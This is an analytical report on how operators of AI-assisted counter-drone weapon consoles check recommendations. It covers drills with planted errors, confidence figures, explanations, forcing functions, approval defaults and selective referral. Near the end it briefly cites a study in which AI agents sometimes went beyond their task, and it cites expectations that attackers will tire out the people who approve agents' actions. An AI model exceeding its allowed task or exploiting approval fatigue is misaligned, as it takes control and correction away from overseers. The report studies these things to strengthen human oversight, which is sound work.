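*On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) expects future tests of human oversight to range from simple checklists to experiments on whether the oversight works. A checklist can confirm that a console has an approve button and a camera window, but testing whether approvals depend on the evidence requires an experiment and people who know how to run one.

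The most direct experiment would show the operator a matched pair of cases, well apart in the drill, with the same label, recommended weapon and time limit but one piece of evidence changed. An operator who approves both has not taken that evidence into account.

| Judgment tested | Evidence when the recommendation is right | Evidence when it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hostility | The camera shows a grenade | The camera shows police markings |
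| Need | The drone is heading for the fuel store | The drone is leaving, and guards are following it to its pilot |
| Effector | An empty field lies behind the drone | A busy road lies behind the drone |
| Timing | The drone is above grass | The drone is above the fuel store for four more seconds |

Testers should also plant errors that nothing on the console could reveal, such as a friendly flight that nobody reported, and score them separately, because a failure to catch those is a fault in the information supplied to the operator. The drills would need realistic queues, radio calls and other duties too, since an operator who checks one drone carefully may stop checking when six arrive.

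Testing operators at realistic error rates takes a long time. If the software is wrong once in 100 times, a drill needs about 2,000 recommendations to include 20 errors, and would last almost four and a half hours at 8 seconds per recommendation. At the error rate in the mammogram experiment, 67 recommendations would be enough, but operators would soon learn to expect mistakes. A base could spread the errors over months of short drills or combine the results of many operators. Combined results would show how well the operators check recommendations as a group, but would not identify those who never check.

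The programme should compare how the operator and software perform as a pair with how the software performs alone and, where possible, how the operator performs alone. Otherwise a base could not know whether its operators' refusals reduced harm. When a refusal delays a justified shot, the programme should also record how long the delay lasted and whether the drone got through, because the break-even point in the 400-recommendation example depends on this.

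Testers cannot safely plant a wrong recommendation on a console connected to a live weapon, and operators who know that the weapon is disconnected may behave differently. Testers could mix recorded tracks into an ordinary shift and block the weapons from firing at those tracks, so that an approval would only be logged. The block would have to be extremely reliable, and operators would have to know that such tests took place. An operator who suspected a test might then hesitate over a real drone.

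## What the screen should show about a recommendation

When the software labels a police drone as hostile, a camera picture of the police markings is little help if the operator has to open two menus to find it. But everything on the screen takes time to read. At about four words a second, a 60-word explanation takes 15 of the 24 seconds in the earlier example. The times below are rough estimates that assume this reading speed and about one second per glance, since there seem to be no public measurements for counter-drone consoles.

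| What the screen shows | Error it could expose | Time to take it in |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence panel with a camera picture | A bird or police drone labelled hostile | 2–3 s |
| Age of the data | The drone has turned since the last detection | Under 1 s |
| Each sensor's own finding | The radar reports a drone and the camera a bird | 1–2 s |
| Predicted path | The wreck would fall on a fuel store | 1 s |
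| Reason for a changed label | The label changed for a poor reason | 2–3 s |
| Confidence figure | The label rests on weak evidence | Under 1 s |
| Explanation in sentences | The software relied on something irrelevant | 5–15 s |
| Alternatives | The gun beat the jammer by a tiny margin | 2–4 s |
| Evidence against the recommendation | A friendly drone is flying nearby | 2–3 s |

### Evidence in one panel

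Doroftei and colleagues give the advice closest to real counter-drone consoles, drawing on trials of several makers' systems. They recommend an "evidence bundle" with every high-priority alert, a single panel showing the map, the latest camera frame, a short history of the track and any radio or identification signals. They report that such panels reduced switching between tabs and helped operators verify contacts faster. They also recommend that selecting a track should automatically point the camera at it.

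Such a panel mainly helps operators who would not otherwise have looked at the camera picture. Showing the latest frame is safer than letting the software pick the frame that best fits its label, which could hide the error if the label is wrong.

Doroftei and colleagues also want the map to show how old each track's data are, for example with a halo that fades. Without such a cue, the operator cannot tell a measured position from a guess. A drone flying at 40 metres a second can be 120 metres from its last measured position after three seconds.

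They also suggest a set of small bars showing how much each sensor contributed to the combined assessment. These could reveal a disagreement between sensors that a single label hides. However, a short camera bar might mean that the camera detected either nothing or a bird, so it would be clearer to state what each sensor found.

They favour showing a drone's predicted path as a cone drawn ahead of its track, which they say helped operators anticipate the drone's movements instead of chasing it. The cone helps operators time a shot because it shows what the drone will probably be above when the round arrives. It is less useful for a hovering quadcopter, which could leave in any direction.

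Doroftei and colleagues recommend that when the software changes a label, it show a short note saying which sensor or feature caused the change. A note such as "now hostile: crossed the fence" lets the operator judge whether the reason is good enough, since a police drone can also cross a fence. They say that operators who saw such reasons judged more accurately how far to trust the system and second-guessed it less, though less second-guessing is an improvement only when the new label is right.

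The advice is plausible, but the published evidence for it is thin. The paper describes general patterns and doesn't name the makers. Even where it calls an effect "measurable", it doesn't report the number of operators or their error rates, or compare the same console with and without a feature. It offers experienced observers' judgment about what helped, but doesn't estimate how many wrong recommendations any feature would stop.

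### Taking things off the screen

Reducing clutter can save the operator time. *Heuristic Automation for Decluttering Tactical Displays* (St John, Smallman and colleagues, 2005) tested this with 27 experienced US Navy users in a simulated air-defence task. An algorithm rated every aircraft and dimmed the symbols of the less threatening ones. Users' responses to threatening aircraft were 25% more timely than with an ordinary display, and the benefit was greatest for threats away from the centre of the screen. The dimming had very little effect on which aircraft users judged to be threats, and they spot-checked the algorithm's ratings.

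Those users could check the ratings because the dimmed aircraft were still on the screen. Doroftei and colleagues go further, recommending grouping low-priority tracks when the display is crowded and offering a "focus mode" centred on one target. At Tower 22, the crew was already concentrating on a returning American drone when the attacker appeared. A focus mode centred on the American drone could have made the attacker even easier to miss.

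Their advice on alerts carries a similar risk. They want alerts with low severity or low certainty to stay unobtrusive, which should reduce false alarms. But a faint contact that might be an attack drone is both uncertain and severe, and operators at a base may need to know about it while there is still time to look.

They also recommend a replay of the last 15 to 30 seconds, which they say helped operators catch near-misses and pick up a track again after something had hidden it. They credit a different feature, a small timeline of each track's recent detections and losses, with helping operators catch up after an interruption. St. John, Smallman and Manes, in *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task*, were sceptical of using instant replay for that purpose and thought it appealed to people because it was familiar and realistic. Replay is also slow, since 30 seconds of it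 takes 7.5 seconds to watch even at four times normal speed, whereas a line on the map can show at a glance where the drone has been.

### The trouble with a confidence figure

A console could warn of a doubtful label by adding a number, such as "hostile, 94%". For this to help, the number has to be *calibrated*, meaning that about 94 of every 100 labels marked 94% are right. It also has to be lower for wrong labels than for right ones. Software that is right 95% of the time and marks every track "95%" is perfectly calibrated, but the operator cannot use that figure to decide which tracks to check.

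Golovchits, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Evidential Deep Learning for Multi-Modal Anti-UAV Detection*, tested how well an uncertainty signal picks out errors in drone detection. They modified the detectors to also estimate how little evidence they had for each answer. Using paired colour and infrared video, they scored how often wrong detections received higher uncertainty than right ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

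Over all detections, the uncertainty signal scored at least 0.96, but 85% of those detections were errors, and most of the errors were easy to spot because their ordinary detection score was already low. Among confident detections, which are the most likely to lead to a recommendation, the uncertainty signal scored about 0.82 and the ordinary detection score about 0.87, with overlapping margins of error. The new signal therefore gave no advantage where an operator would need it most. A score of 0.82 means that when a wrong and a right confident detection are picked at random, the wrong one will look more certain about 18% of the time.

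Calibration can also fail when conditions change. In another of their tests, software combined video, sound and radio signals to decide whether a drone was present. With noise added to the video and sound, one version was right 97.5% of the time, and its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 9 percentage points. With noise added to all three, accuracy fell to 64%, the gap grew to 33 points, and the software reported a drone almost every time. The test used only 33 separate recordings, so the figures could easily differ elsewhere.

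The way that version combined its sensors has a further weakness. If two sensors have uncertainties *u*₁ and *u*₂, and *K* measures the conflict between their findings, the combined uncertainty is:

$$u = \frac{u_1 u_2}{1-K}$$

Suppose the radar assigns 0.8 to "drone" and the camera assigns 0.8 to "bird", and each leaves 0.2 as uncertainty. The conflict is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so the combined uncertainty is (0.2 × 0.2)/(1 − 0.64), or about 0.11. That is lower than either sensor's own uncertainty, even though the sensors contradict each other. The software would give "drone" and "bird" 0.44 each, but an operator who saw only "uncertainty: 11%" would think the identification was nearly settled.

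A badly calibrated number can mislead even a sensible operator. With the figures used earlier, a check is worthwhile if the chance of an error is above 2.5%, so an operator who sees a label marked "99%" would skip it. If such labels are right only 90% of the time, the chance of an error is 10%, four times the threshold, and the operator should have checked. Without the number, the operator might have looked at the camera.

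People respond to an AI's stated confidence. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants rated their confidence in their own decisions at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. People can also learn to correct for a misleading figure. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants got better with practice at predicting from an AI's stated confidence whether it was right, even when higher confidence meant lower accuracy. Counter-drone operators would find this harder, because they see few errors and may never learn which labels were wrong. They could practise in drills, but a software update might change what the number means.

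*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) cites a survey experiment in which overstating an AI's confidence made people's final decisions more accurate. It also cites earlier work in which showing the AI's confidence helped people adjust their trust but was not enough to improve joint decisions. Overstating confidence could raise average accuracy by making people less likely to reject good advice, but it would also make operators more likely to approve the wrong shots.

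A base should therefore leave the confidence figure off the screen until someone has tested it on the drones and weather the base expects, with a specific check of high-confidence labels. In the meantime, showing what each sensor found is a safer way to convey doubt.

### Explanations can make wrong advice more convincing

An explanation shows the software's reasons, such as by highlighting part of a picture, charting the most important features or giving a few sentences of text. It can help the operator notice an error if the reason is clearly bad, such as "hostile because it has no transponder". But a fluent explanation can also make the operator more likely to accept a wrong label.

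*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of presenting the same kinds of explanation. The 57 participants reviewed 20 alerts about possible cyberattacks on drones, after the event. The software was right about 14 alerts and wrong about six. One group saw only the software's verdict, another could explore the reasons for it on a dashboard of charts, and the third could ask a chatbot about the reasons. Participants gave an answer before and after using their interface.

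| | No explanation | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final agreement with the software | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Switched to the software's answer when it was right and they had been wrong | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Kept their own answer when it was right and the software was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Correct final decisions | 62% | 74% | 71% |

Both kinds of explanation improved overall accuracy but also led people to abandon more of their own correct answers. Someone who accepted every verdict would have been right 70% of the time. The dashboard group did only slightly better than that, and the chatbot group hardly better at all. People also seemed more likely to abandon correct answers with the chatbot than with the dashboard. But the difference between the two interfaces could be chance, because each group had only 19 people, their scores varied widely, and the published tests compare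 all three groups together.

The participants had experience with AI, but they were not deciding whether to fire at a drone and had no 24-second deadline. A hurried operator would have less time to question a chatbot and might accept its first answer.

Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 experiments with 19,774 participants in medicine, defence and other fields. They concluded that explanations may make a system more acceptable but are often not enough to improve decisions or reduce automation bias. Complicated explanations can overload people, and very simple ones can hide uncertainty. In one experiment they describe, coloured heatmaps helped radiologists when the AI was right but encouraged over-diagnosis when it was wrong, though the overall differences between groups were not significant.

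Explanations can also raise people's confidence without improving their judgment. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), adding explanations to an AI's predictions raised participants' average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 but did not improve their accuracy. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 participants, in which longer explanations increased participants' confidence in an AI's answers but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

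One exception, cited by Romeo and Conti, is a maze-solving study by Vasconcelos and colleagues with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance under some conditions. Vasconcelos and colleagues argued that people weigh the effort of using an explanation against its benefit, so an easy explanation is most valuable in a hard task. An operator at a counter-drone console can check "object hanging below, see picture" against the camera in a second or two, but has no quick way to check "movement consistent with hostile intent", though it is almost as short.

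### Alternatives and near ties

Showing alternatives could expose a poor choice of weapon, but ranking them involves a trade-off. In the experiment by Rovira and her colleagues, only the unranked list avoided misleading people when the aid was wrong, though ranking helped more when the aid was right.

One compromise is to rank the options only when the best is clearly ahead. In the earlier example with three drones, leaving the unidentified object C alone barely beat jamming it. The screen could show the two plans side by side, labeled "almost equal", with a note that jamming becomes better if the chance that C is hostile rises from 30% to 31%. An operator who has just heard about a friendly flight could then use that knowledge to choose. The screen would also have to show that jamming C takes the jammer away from drone B and assigns the gun to B instead.

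This would take perhaps four seconds to read, and no experiment described here has tested it. Someone would also have to decide how close two plans must be to count as equal. If the threshold is too loose, the operator will constantly have to make choices that the software could have made.

A list of weapons cannot show the operator that a drone is harmless, because every option on it is a way to stop the drone. At least one option should be to hold fire or keep tracking the drone. Doroftei and colleagues add that the interface should show which actions local law permits, because many civilian operators in Europe are allowed to detect a drone but not to act against it.

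### Evidence against the recommendation

The US Navy tried to put contrary evidence on the screen in the 1990s, after the Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Its research programme, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), built a prototype display for a ship's captain and tactical action officer. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) reported that in early tests experienced officers confused track numbers, remembered aircraft as descending when they were climbing, and held on to their first assessment despite new information. The Vincennes crew had also reported that the airliner was descending while it was climbing. The prototype added an arrow showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, which officers using existing systems had to work out for themselves.

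*Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* (Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison) distinguishes *command displays*, which tell people what to do, from *status displays*, which show what is known. A counter-drone recommendation shown on its own is a command display. The Navy's designers preferred status displays, and officers who tried early versions said they wanted access to the raw data when deciding whether to engage.

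A panel called "basis for assessment" listed the evidence for and against the assessment of a track, and the assumptions needed to accept it. To treat an aircraft as a threat, for example, an officer might have to assume it was armed, and could then send a friendly aircraft to look. Hutchins and colleagues also wanted the panel to make missing information obvious. They cited research on Army intelligence analysts, who were less prone to favour confirming evidence when a display explicitly showed the uncertainty about enemy positions.

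Morrison and colleagues tested the prototype with eight expert Navy teams. Each team worked through two scenarios with it and two without. Teams using the prototype identified more of the critical contacts early and midway through a scenario and were more likely to take defensive action in time. They also had less need to exchange basic information by voice.

These results show that the display helped teams notice and respond to threats, but the published measures do not include mistaken shots, so we cannot tell whether showing contrary evidence prevented any. The researchers also could not separate the effects of individual panels. Officers said that "basis for assessment" helped substantially when the data conflicted and they had time to read it. However, they spent more time on the quick summaries at the top of the screen, and a drone operator with 24 seconds would probably do the same.

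On a counter-drone console, the panel would have to shrink to a line or two giving the most important fact against the recommendation and the most important gap in the information. If the line is always full of trivial doubts, operators will learn to ignore it. An empty line could also mislead them, because they might assume the software had checked everything, so a message such as "No friendly flight listed; list 6 minutes old" is less misleading than a blank.

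### A sample screen for one track

Suppose the software recommends the gun against a police drone that it has labelled hostile. The drone is too far away for the camera to show its markings clearly. A screen based on the evidence above might contain:

| Part of the screen | What it shows | Judgment it helps with |
|---|---|---|
| Camera picture, the largest item | A quadcopter with nothing visible underneath; the frame is half a second old | Hostility |
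| Against and unknown, directly below | "Police drone reported nearby, 14:02. Flight list 6 minutes old." | Hostility |
| Label and reason | "Hostile, was unknown: crossed the fence" | Hostility |
| Sensor findings | "Radar: quadcopter. Camera: quadcopter. Radio: pilot 900 metres east." | Hostility and need |
| Map | The drone's predicted path, and the gun's line of fire crossing a road | Effector and timing |
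| Options | Gun, recommended, 40 seconds left; jammer, 20 seconds left; keep following | Need, effector and timing |

The countdown for each weapon is based on another TADMUS panel, which used bars to show the earliest and latest useful moment for each action. From the countdowns, the operator can see that a call to the police may leave too little time to use the jammer but enough to use the gun.

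Reading everything would take about 12 seconds, half of the 24-second window. With only four seconds for each of six drones, the operator could take in the picture and the line below it, so these come first. They would be enough to raise a doubt about the police drone, but the operator would miss the road behind it.

The screen shows no overall confidence figure, because the operator might trust an untested number and skip the picture. It has no chatbot or paragraph of reasoning, since reading either could use up the time available to decide and make the wrong label more convincing. Raw radar data, logs and settings are one press away because few decisions would need them. Other tracks are dimmed but still visible, so the operator can notice a second drone. The screen also leaves out the full list of plans, as most of them would be slightly different ways of shooting at the same police drone.

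## How the approval step can be arranged

The sample screen puts the report of a police drone directly below the camera picture, but an operator can still press "approve" without reading it. Designers can also change the approval step itself, including what the operator must do first and what happens if they do nothing.

### Making people think before they accept advice

A *cognitive forcing function* interrupts a quick decision to prompt more careful thought. Doctors used checklists and diagnostic time-outs for this purpose before researchers tried similar designs with AI. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) compared three such designs with two ordinary ones, using 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI that identified it correctly 75% of the time. The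 three forcing designs required them to click to see the AI's suggestion, answer before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it. The ordinary designs showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

When the AI was wrong, people using the ordinary designs chose its ingredient 64% of the time and the right one 8% of the time. With the forcing designs, they chose the AI's ingredient 48% of the time and the right one 27% of the time. People without any AI chose the right ingredient for 49% of the same meals, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice. Over all the meals, accuracy was almost identical with the two kinds of design, and none of the three forcing designs clearly beat the others.

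People found the forcing designs more complex. Those who liked and trusted their version less tended to do better when the AI was wrong, so a base that chose a console by operator preference might pick the one that protects least against AI errors. On the full task, which included choosing a substitute ingredient, the forcing designs significantly improved performance when the AI was wrong only for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

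Later evidence on prompting people with questions is mixed. A doctoral dissertation on military cyber intelligence describes an experiment in which 156 participants each used one of three aids against automation bias, or no aid. Questions that challenged the AI's conclusion worked best. They raised accuracy by 13 percentage points, and by more when the evidence was ambiguous. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), reflective questions prompted more critical thought, but people still tended to follow the AI when it was wrong. A counter-drone operator would also need time to read and answer a question.

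### Judging the drone before seeing the advice

The best evidence that forcing can work under time pressure comes from the alien-medicine puzzles described earlier, in which hurried participants followed wrong advice less often if they answered first. Swaroop and colleagues found that participants who answered first took 55 seconds per puzzle instead of 41, with about the same average accuracy.

If answering first lengthened a four-second approval by the same proportion, approvals for six drones would take 32 seconds, longer than the 24-second window. Rieger and Manzey's luggage experiment is more encouraging about short deadlines, since a 4.5-second limit did not hurt the performance of people who inspected the image before getting advice.

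A console could avoid most of the delay by collecting the operator's judgment before the software recommends a weapon. In the worked example, 28 seconds pass between detection and recommendation. If the camera has a usable picture after 24 seconds, the operator could press "friendly", "hostile" or "unsure" while the software is still choosing a weapon. The console would have to hide its own label until the operator had answered, because a label such as "hostile quadcopter" would suggest an answer.

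Withholding the recommendation seems to matter more than adding tools for examining it. Benk and Miller found that people who explored the evidence without a recommendation demanded about as much proof as people with no AI, while those who had similar tools and a recommendation demanded less. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports two experiments on legal verdicts. When the AI's advice was wrong, people who judged before seeing it were more accurate than those who judged afterwards. When the advice was right, seeing it first appeared to help in one experiment but made no significant difference in the larger one.

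A clear picture may keep people from being swayed by a label they see. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 Australian officer cadets filmed scenes through the sights of a simulated remote gun and asked them to decide whether to shoot a person who might be a threat. Neither right nor wrong AI labels detectably changed the cadets' decisions, apparently because they trusted their own eyes. But the labels only named objects and did not recommend shooting, and a drone nearly two kilometres away may look like little more than a dot.

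Having the operator judge before seeing the software's answer has little value if the operator switches to that answer at the first disagreement, as most people did in the simulation where a robot gave its opinion second. If the operator has pressed "friendly" and the software's label is "hostile", the console should show the evidence for both before it offers a weapon.

### Confirming identity and weapon separately

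A console can split approval into two questions, first whether the drone is hostile and then whether to use the recommended gun. The second question would appear beside a map showing the line of fire. An operator who had been studying a grenade on the drone through the camera would then have a separate reason to check what lies behind the drone, such as a road.

Splitting approval into separate decisions about the target and the weapon also makes refusals clearer. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners who use AI agents, recommends letting users distinguish between forbidding one action and forbidding every route to the same result. In counter-drone software, an operator could answer "not the gun", after which the software may propose the jammer, or "not hostile", after which it should stop proposing weapons against that track.

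The evidence for splitting the approval into smaller questions is indirect. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 questions about which an AI had low confidence, 76 of which it got wrong. Showing people the AI's top two answers helped when it was right but gave no meaningful gain when it was wrong. People who answered smaller parts of the question without seeing the AI's answers did not show the same pattern. The benefit may have come from hiding the answers rather than from dividing the question, so a console that shows the software's answer to each smaller question, such as whether the drone is hostile, might achieve very little.

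The second confirmation might take one or two seconds. That is manageable for a single drone, but confirming six could use half the available time. The operator could save time by confirming each drone's identity as its picture arrives, leaving only the weapons to approve at the end.

### More effort for what cannot be undone

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an approval gate that sorts an AI agent's actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone could undo them. The gate blocks some actions, allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person. This design pattern is untested, but it adapts easily to effectors.

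| Effect | What the operator might have to do |
|---|---|
| Follow the drone with a camera | Nothing; the software does it automatically |
| Jam it over empty ground | Press once |
| Jam it near aircraft that rely on satellite navigation | Confirm that no friendly aircraft is at risk |
| Fire a gun or laser | Confirm the target on the camera picture, then the line of fire on the map |

Any extra effort in the approval step should require the operator to look at evidence. Holding a button down for two seconds takes time, but an operator can do it from habit while looking elsewhere. Touching the drone in the camera picture at least requires finding it there.

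Making some weapons harder to approve than others could also distort the operator's choice. If approving the jammer takes one press and approving the gun takes three, a hurried operator may choose the jammer against a drone controlled through a fibre-optic cable, which jamming cannot stop. The console should therefore show clearly which weapons would work.

Users can get used to extra checks or find ways around them. Kahn and colleagues' 2024 paper on automation bias describes how Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023 and added alerts and checks to keep drivers attentive while the car steered itself. Drivers could ignore some of the new safety features, and US regulators opened another investigation four months later.

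### Enforced pauses

A pause can come before the advice, to give people time to form their own view, or after it, to stop them from accepting it immediately. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested both on people answering science questions with a simulated AI. When participants had rated their trust in the AI above 8 out of 10, a compulsory 10-second wait after the advice reduced overreliance and improved accuracy. When trust was below 5, the same wait was placed before the advice to make people take good advice more seriously, but it did not help.

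The same study suggests using interruptions sparingly. Showing people an argument against the AI's answer only when their trust was high worked better than showing one every time. This required a measure of their trust, which participants reported after each question. Counter-drone operators would hardly have time to do that, and attempts to infer trust from earlier answers were only moderately successful.

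A console could instead start the pause when it detects an event such as a disagreement between radar and camera or a change of recommendation from jammer to gun. Ten seconds would still be too long for most of the fast drones in the earlier examples, but it would suit the slow quadcopter that leaves 87 seconds to decide. For six drones at once, consecutive ten-second pauses would take a minute, while simultaneous pauses would have the same flaw as the proposed five-second rule.

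People also slow down without being made to when they have something to lose. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), participants who risked losing money spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the AI's advice, though the effect on how well they used the advice varied.

### Consent, veto and silence

Cummings and Mitchell's *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* compared four versions of drone control software. The operator gave the order to fire in three of them, while the fourth fired unless the operator vetoed it during a warning of up to 30 seconds. Twelve people, most with military or piloting experience or in officer training, each supervised four simulated drones attacking a list of targets. Commanders sometimes cancelled a target by chat message, so the reason to veto appeared in a different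 window from the warning.

Participants destroyed eight cancelled targets, seven of them in the busier of two sessions. The veto group made more of these errors than two of the other groups, but so did the group with the least automation. With only three people in each group, the differences were not significant. In a fuller report on the experiment, *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) found that the veto version performed best on several measures. The clearest finding is that a heavier workload significantly increased wrong shots, while the firing arrangement had no significant effect on them.

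Consent and veto differ most when the operator does not answer. *Integrating Counter-UAS Systems into the UTM System for Reliable Decision Making* (2021) proposes a civil protocol for drones that stay in the air beyond their permitted time. If the drone's pilot does not respond before a time-out, the authority permits the counter-drone system to stop the drone. The pilot's silence is at least some evidence that the drone is a problem, but a console operator who does not answer may only be busy, which gives no new reason to fire.

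The right default when the operator doesn't answer depends on how likely the drone is to be hostile and how much harm each mistake would do. If a drone is 90% likely to be hostile, firing without an answer reduces expected harm only if a wrong shot does less than nine times as much harm as letting an attacker through. At 60%, the limit is 1.5 times. A base might therefore let a jammer switch on automatically against a drone that is almost certainly hostile, but have a gun pointing towards houses hold fire. The console should show the default beside the countdown, because an operator who expects "hold" could otherwise allow a shot by not responding.

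The default can also be a cautious action that leaves the main decision open. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) proposes this for autonomous ships. The software suggests a single careful manoeuvre while a person works out what is happening, and the person can override it at any time. A base could sound the alarm to take cover or launch an interceptor that it can recall. In the worked example, launch and flight take about 10 seconds. If the interceptor left as soon as the recommendation appeared and waited near the 500-metre line, the operator could decide until about a second before the drone arrived, extending the window from 24 seconds to about 33. But decoys could draw out interceptors that the base needs later.

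### Batches and second opinions

In batch approval, which pairings a batch may contain matters more than how many. Suppose the software recommends weapons against six drones. Five of the recommendations each have a 1% chance of being wrong, and the sixth has a 40% chance. If the errors are independent, a batch of all six has a 43% chance of containing at least one error. Removing the sixth cuts this to 5%. A console could exclude from batches any track on which the sensors disagree, or any shot that would pass over people.

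If batch approval were banned, an operator facing six drones would have to approve a weapon for each one separately, and could easily stop checking the recommendations. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes "approval fatigue" among people who supervise AI agents on computers, who stop paying attention to what they approve after many requests for permission. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* said they had given up reviewing the information because of time pressure, fatigue or overload.

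Requiring two people to approve a weapon would catch 84% of errors if each independently caught 60%, but two people looking at the same label are unlikely to be independent. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and their co-authors reported in 2000 that two-person crews in a flight simulation were as likely as people working alone to follow wrong automated advice. Requiring both people to agree also blocks more correct shots. If each independently refuses 5% of them, the pair refuses almost 10%.

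When six drones arrive together, it may be better for two operators to take three each, with 8 seconds per drone, than for both to review all six in the same time. A second opinion is more useful from someone with different information. At Fort Hancock, another soldier at the same screen might have accepted the same mistake, while someone from the border agency could have recognised the drone as the agency's own.

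### Training and limits on workload

Training is cheaper than a new console, but the evidence that it works is patchy. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on the West Point experiment, told Defense One (2026) that the results suggested training against automation bias "could be effective", but the experiment did not test a training course. Skitka and her co-authors did test such training and found that it reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Buçinca and colleagues write that in medicine, interventions at the moment of decision have improved diagnosis more than teaching doctors about bias beforehand.

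Operators may check recommendations more carefully if they have experienced the software's mistakes than if they have only been warned about them. In 2008 Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey reported a laboratory experiment in which 24 people used an automated aid to diagnose faults in a simulated life-support system. Those who had seen the aid fail in training later checked its advice more thoroughly, though still not completely. This supports drills with planted wrong recommendations, provided crews learn afterwards what they missed and what evidence would have revealed it. Drills also need plenty of correct recommendations so operators do not learn to refuse everything.

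Crews should sometimes work without the aid, too. In a flight-simulator experiment by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues, some participants took over engine monitoring by hand for ten minutes mid-session. They later caught significantly more automation failures than participants who had relied on the automation throughout. A counter-drone crew could spend part of each drill identifying tracks from the raw radar and camera pictures. Part-time operators probably need this most, since they have few other chances to learn what a bird looks like on radar. The Patriot crews' narrow training is a reason to include friendly aircraft and harmless objects in these drills as well as attacks.

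Practice doesn't remove the limit on how much one person can check. In Cummings and Mitchell's study, overloaded participants who temporarily concentrated on fewer drones did better than those who tried to supervise all four. A base could cap the number of tracks awaiting a decision on one console and send the rest to another.

A limit on shift length is harder to set. Even the eight-hour night shift that the Army introduced after Tower 22 leaves operators watching a screen for much too long without a change. In Norman Mackworth's experiments on radar watch-keeping in the 1940s, people missed more signals after the first half-hour. Frequent rotation between the console and other duties would therefore be a sensible addition to shorter shifts.

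### Sending only the doubtful tracks to a person

Most of these arrangements take time that an operator facing several drones does not have. *Selective referral* saves time because the software handles routine cases and sends only the doubtful ones to a person. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft has argued for a similar approach to AI agents, in which people review only actions that are uncertain or high-impact.

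Selective referral relies on rules that somebody approved beforehand, and those rules can be too permissive. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people supervised an AI agent that sometimes went beyond its task. In an analysis of the first 94 participants, the share of overreaching actions blocked was 25 percentage points lower with written rules than with case-by-case approval. People deciding case by case still approved 40% of the overreaching actions they saw. A commander's staff could write better rules than the participants did, but they would still have to anticipate the drones that might appear.

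The software also has to identify when its answers are doubtful. The drone-detection tests showed that uncertainty scores are an imperfect way to find the errors among confident detections. A base could add simpler reasons for referring a track to the operator, such as a recent report of a friendly flight or a disagreement between sensors. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, people who were shown an AI's answers to doubtful questions adopted the wrong ones more often than not, which is a reason to hide the software's answer at first when a track is referred to the operator.

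### Six drones, one of them doubtful

Suppose six drones arrive together, the software recommends engaging all of them, and the error rates are the same as in the batch example. In 100 such attacks, 5 of the 500 routine tracks and 40 of the 100 doubtful tracks would be harmless.

In the first arrangement, the operator must approve each engagement and has 4 seconds for each. In the second, the commander has authorised the software to engage routine tracks, and the operator spends all 24 seconds on the doubtful one. Assume that the operator catches 30% of wrong recommendations in 4 seconds and 80% in 24 seconds, wrongly refuses 5% of correct ones either way, and that every weapon works. These rates are invented because nobody seems to have measured them at a counter-drone console.

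| Expected number in 100 attacks | Six approvals | One careful judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless objects engaged on routine tracks | 3.5 | 5 |
| Harmless objects engaged on doubtful tracks | 28 | 8 |
| All harmless objects engaged | 31.5 | 13 |
| Attack drones wrongly refused | 28 | 3 |

One careful judgment does much better on these assumptions. It allows slightly more mistakes on routine tracks but prevents 20 on doubtful ones. It also removes the risk that a single slow approval will make the operator miss the deadline for the last drone.

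The advantage of careful judgment depends on the software sorting the tracks well. If operators caught 60% of errors in a 4-second look, instead of 30%, six approvals would lead to 18 wrong engagements, still more than the 13 from careful judgment. But if, in addition, 5% of the routine tracks were harmless, instead of 1%, careful judgment would lead to 33 wrong engagements and the six approvals to 26. Errors may also occur in groups. If nobody has told the base about a flight of five friendly drones, the software could treat all five as routine targets.

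An attacker could try to make every drone look doubtful, which would bring back the operator's queue. According to the *Singapore Consensus*, Google DeepMind researchers expect attackers to target AI agents by deliberately tiring out the people who approve the agents' actions. The base therefore needs another time-out default for when there are more doubtful tracks than the operator can judge.

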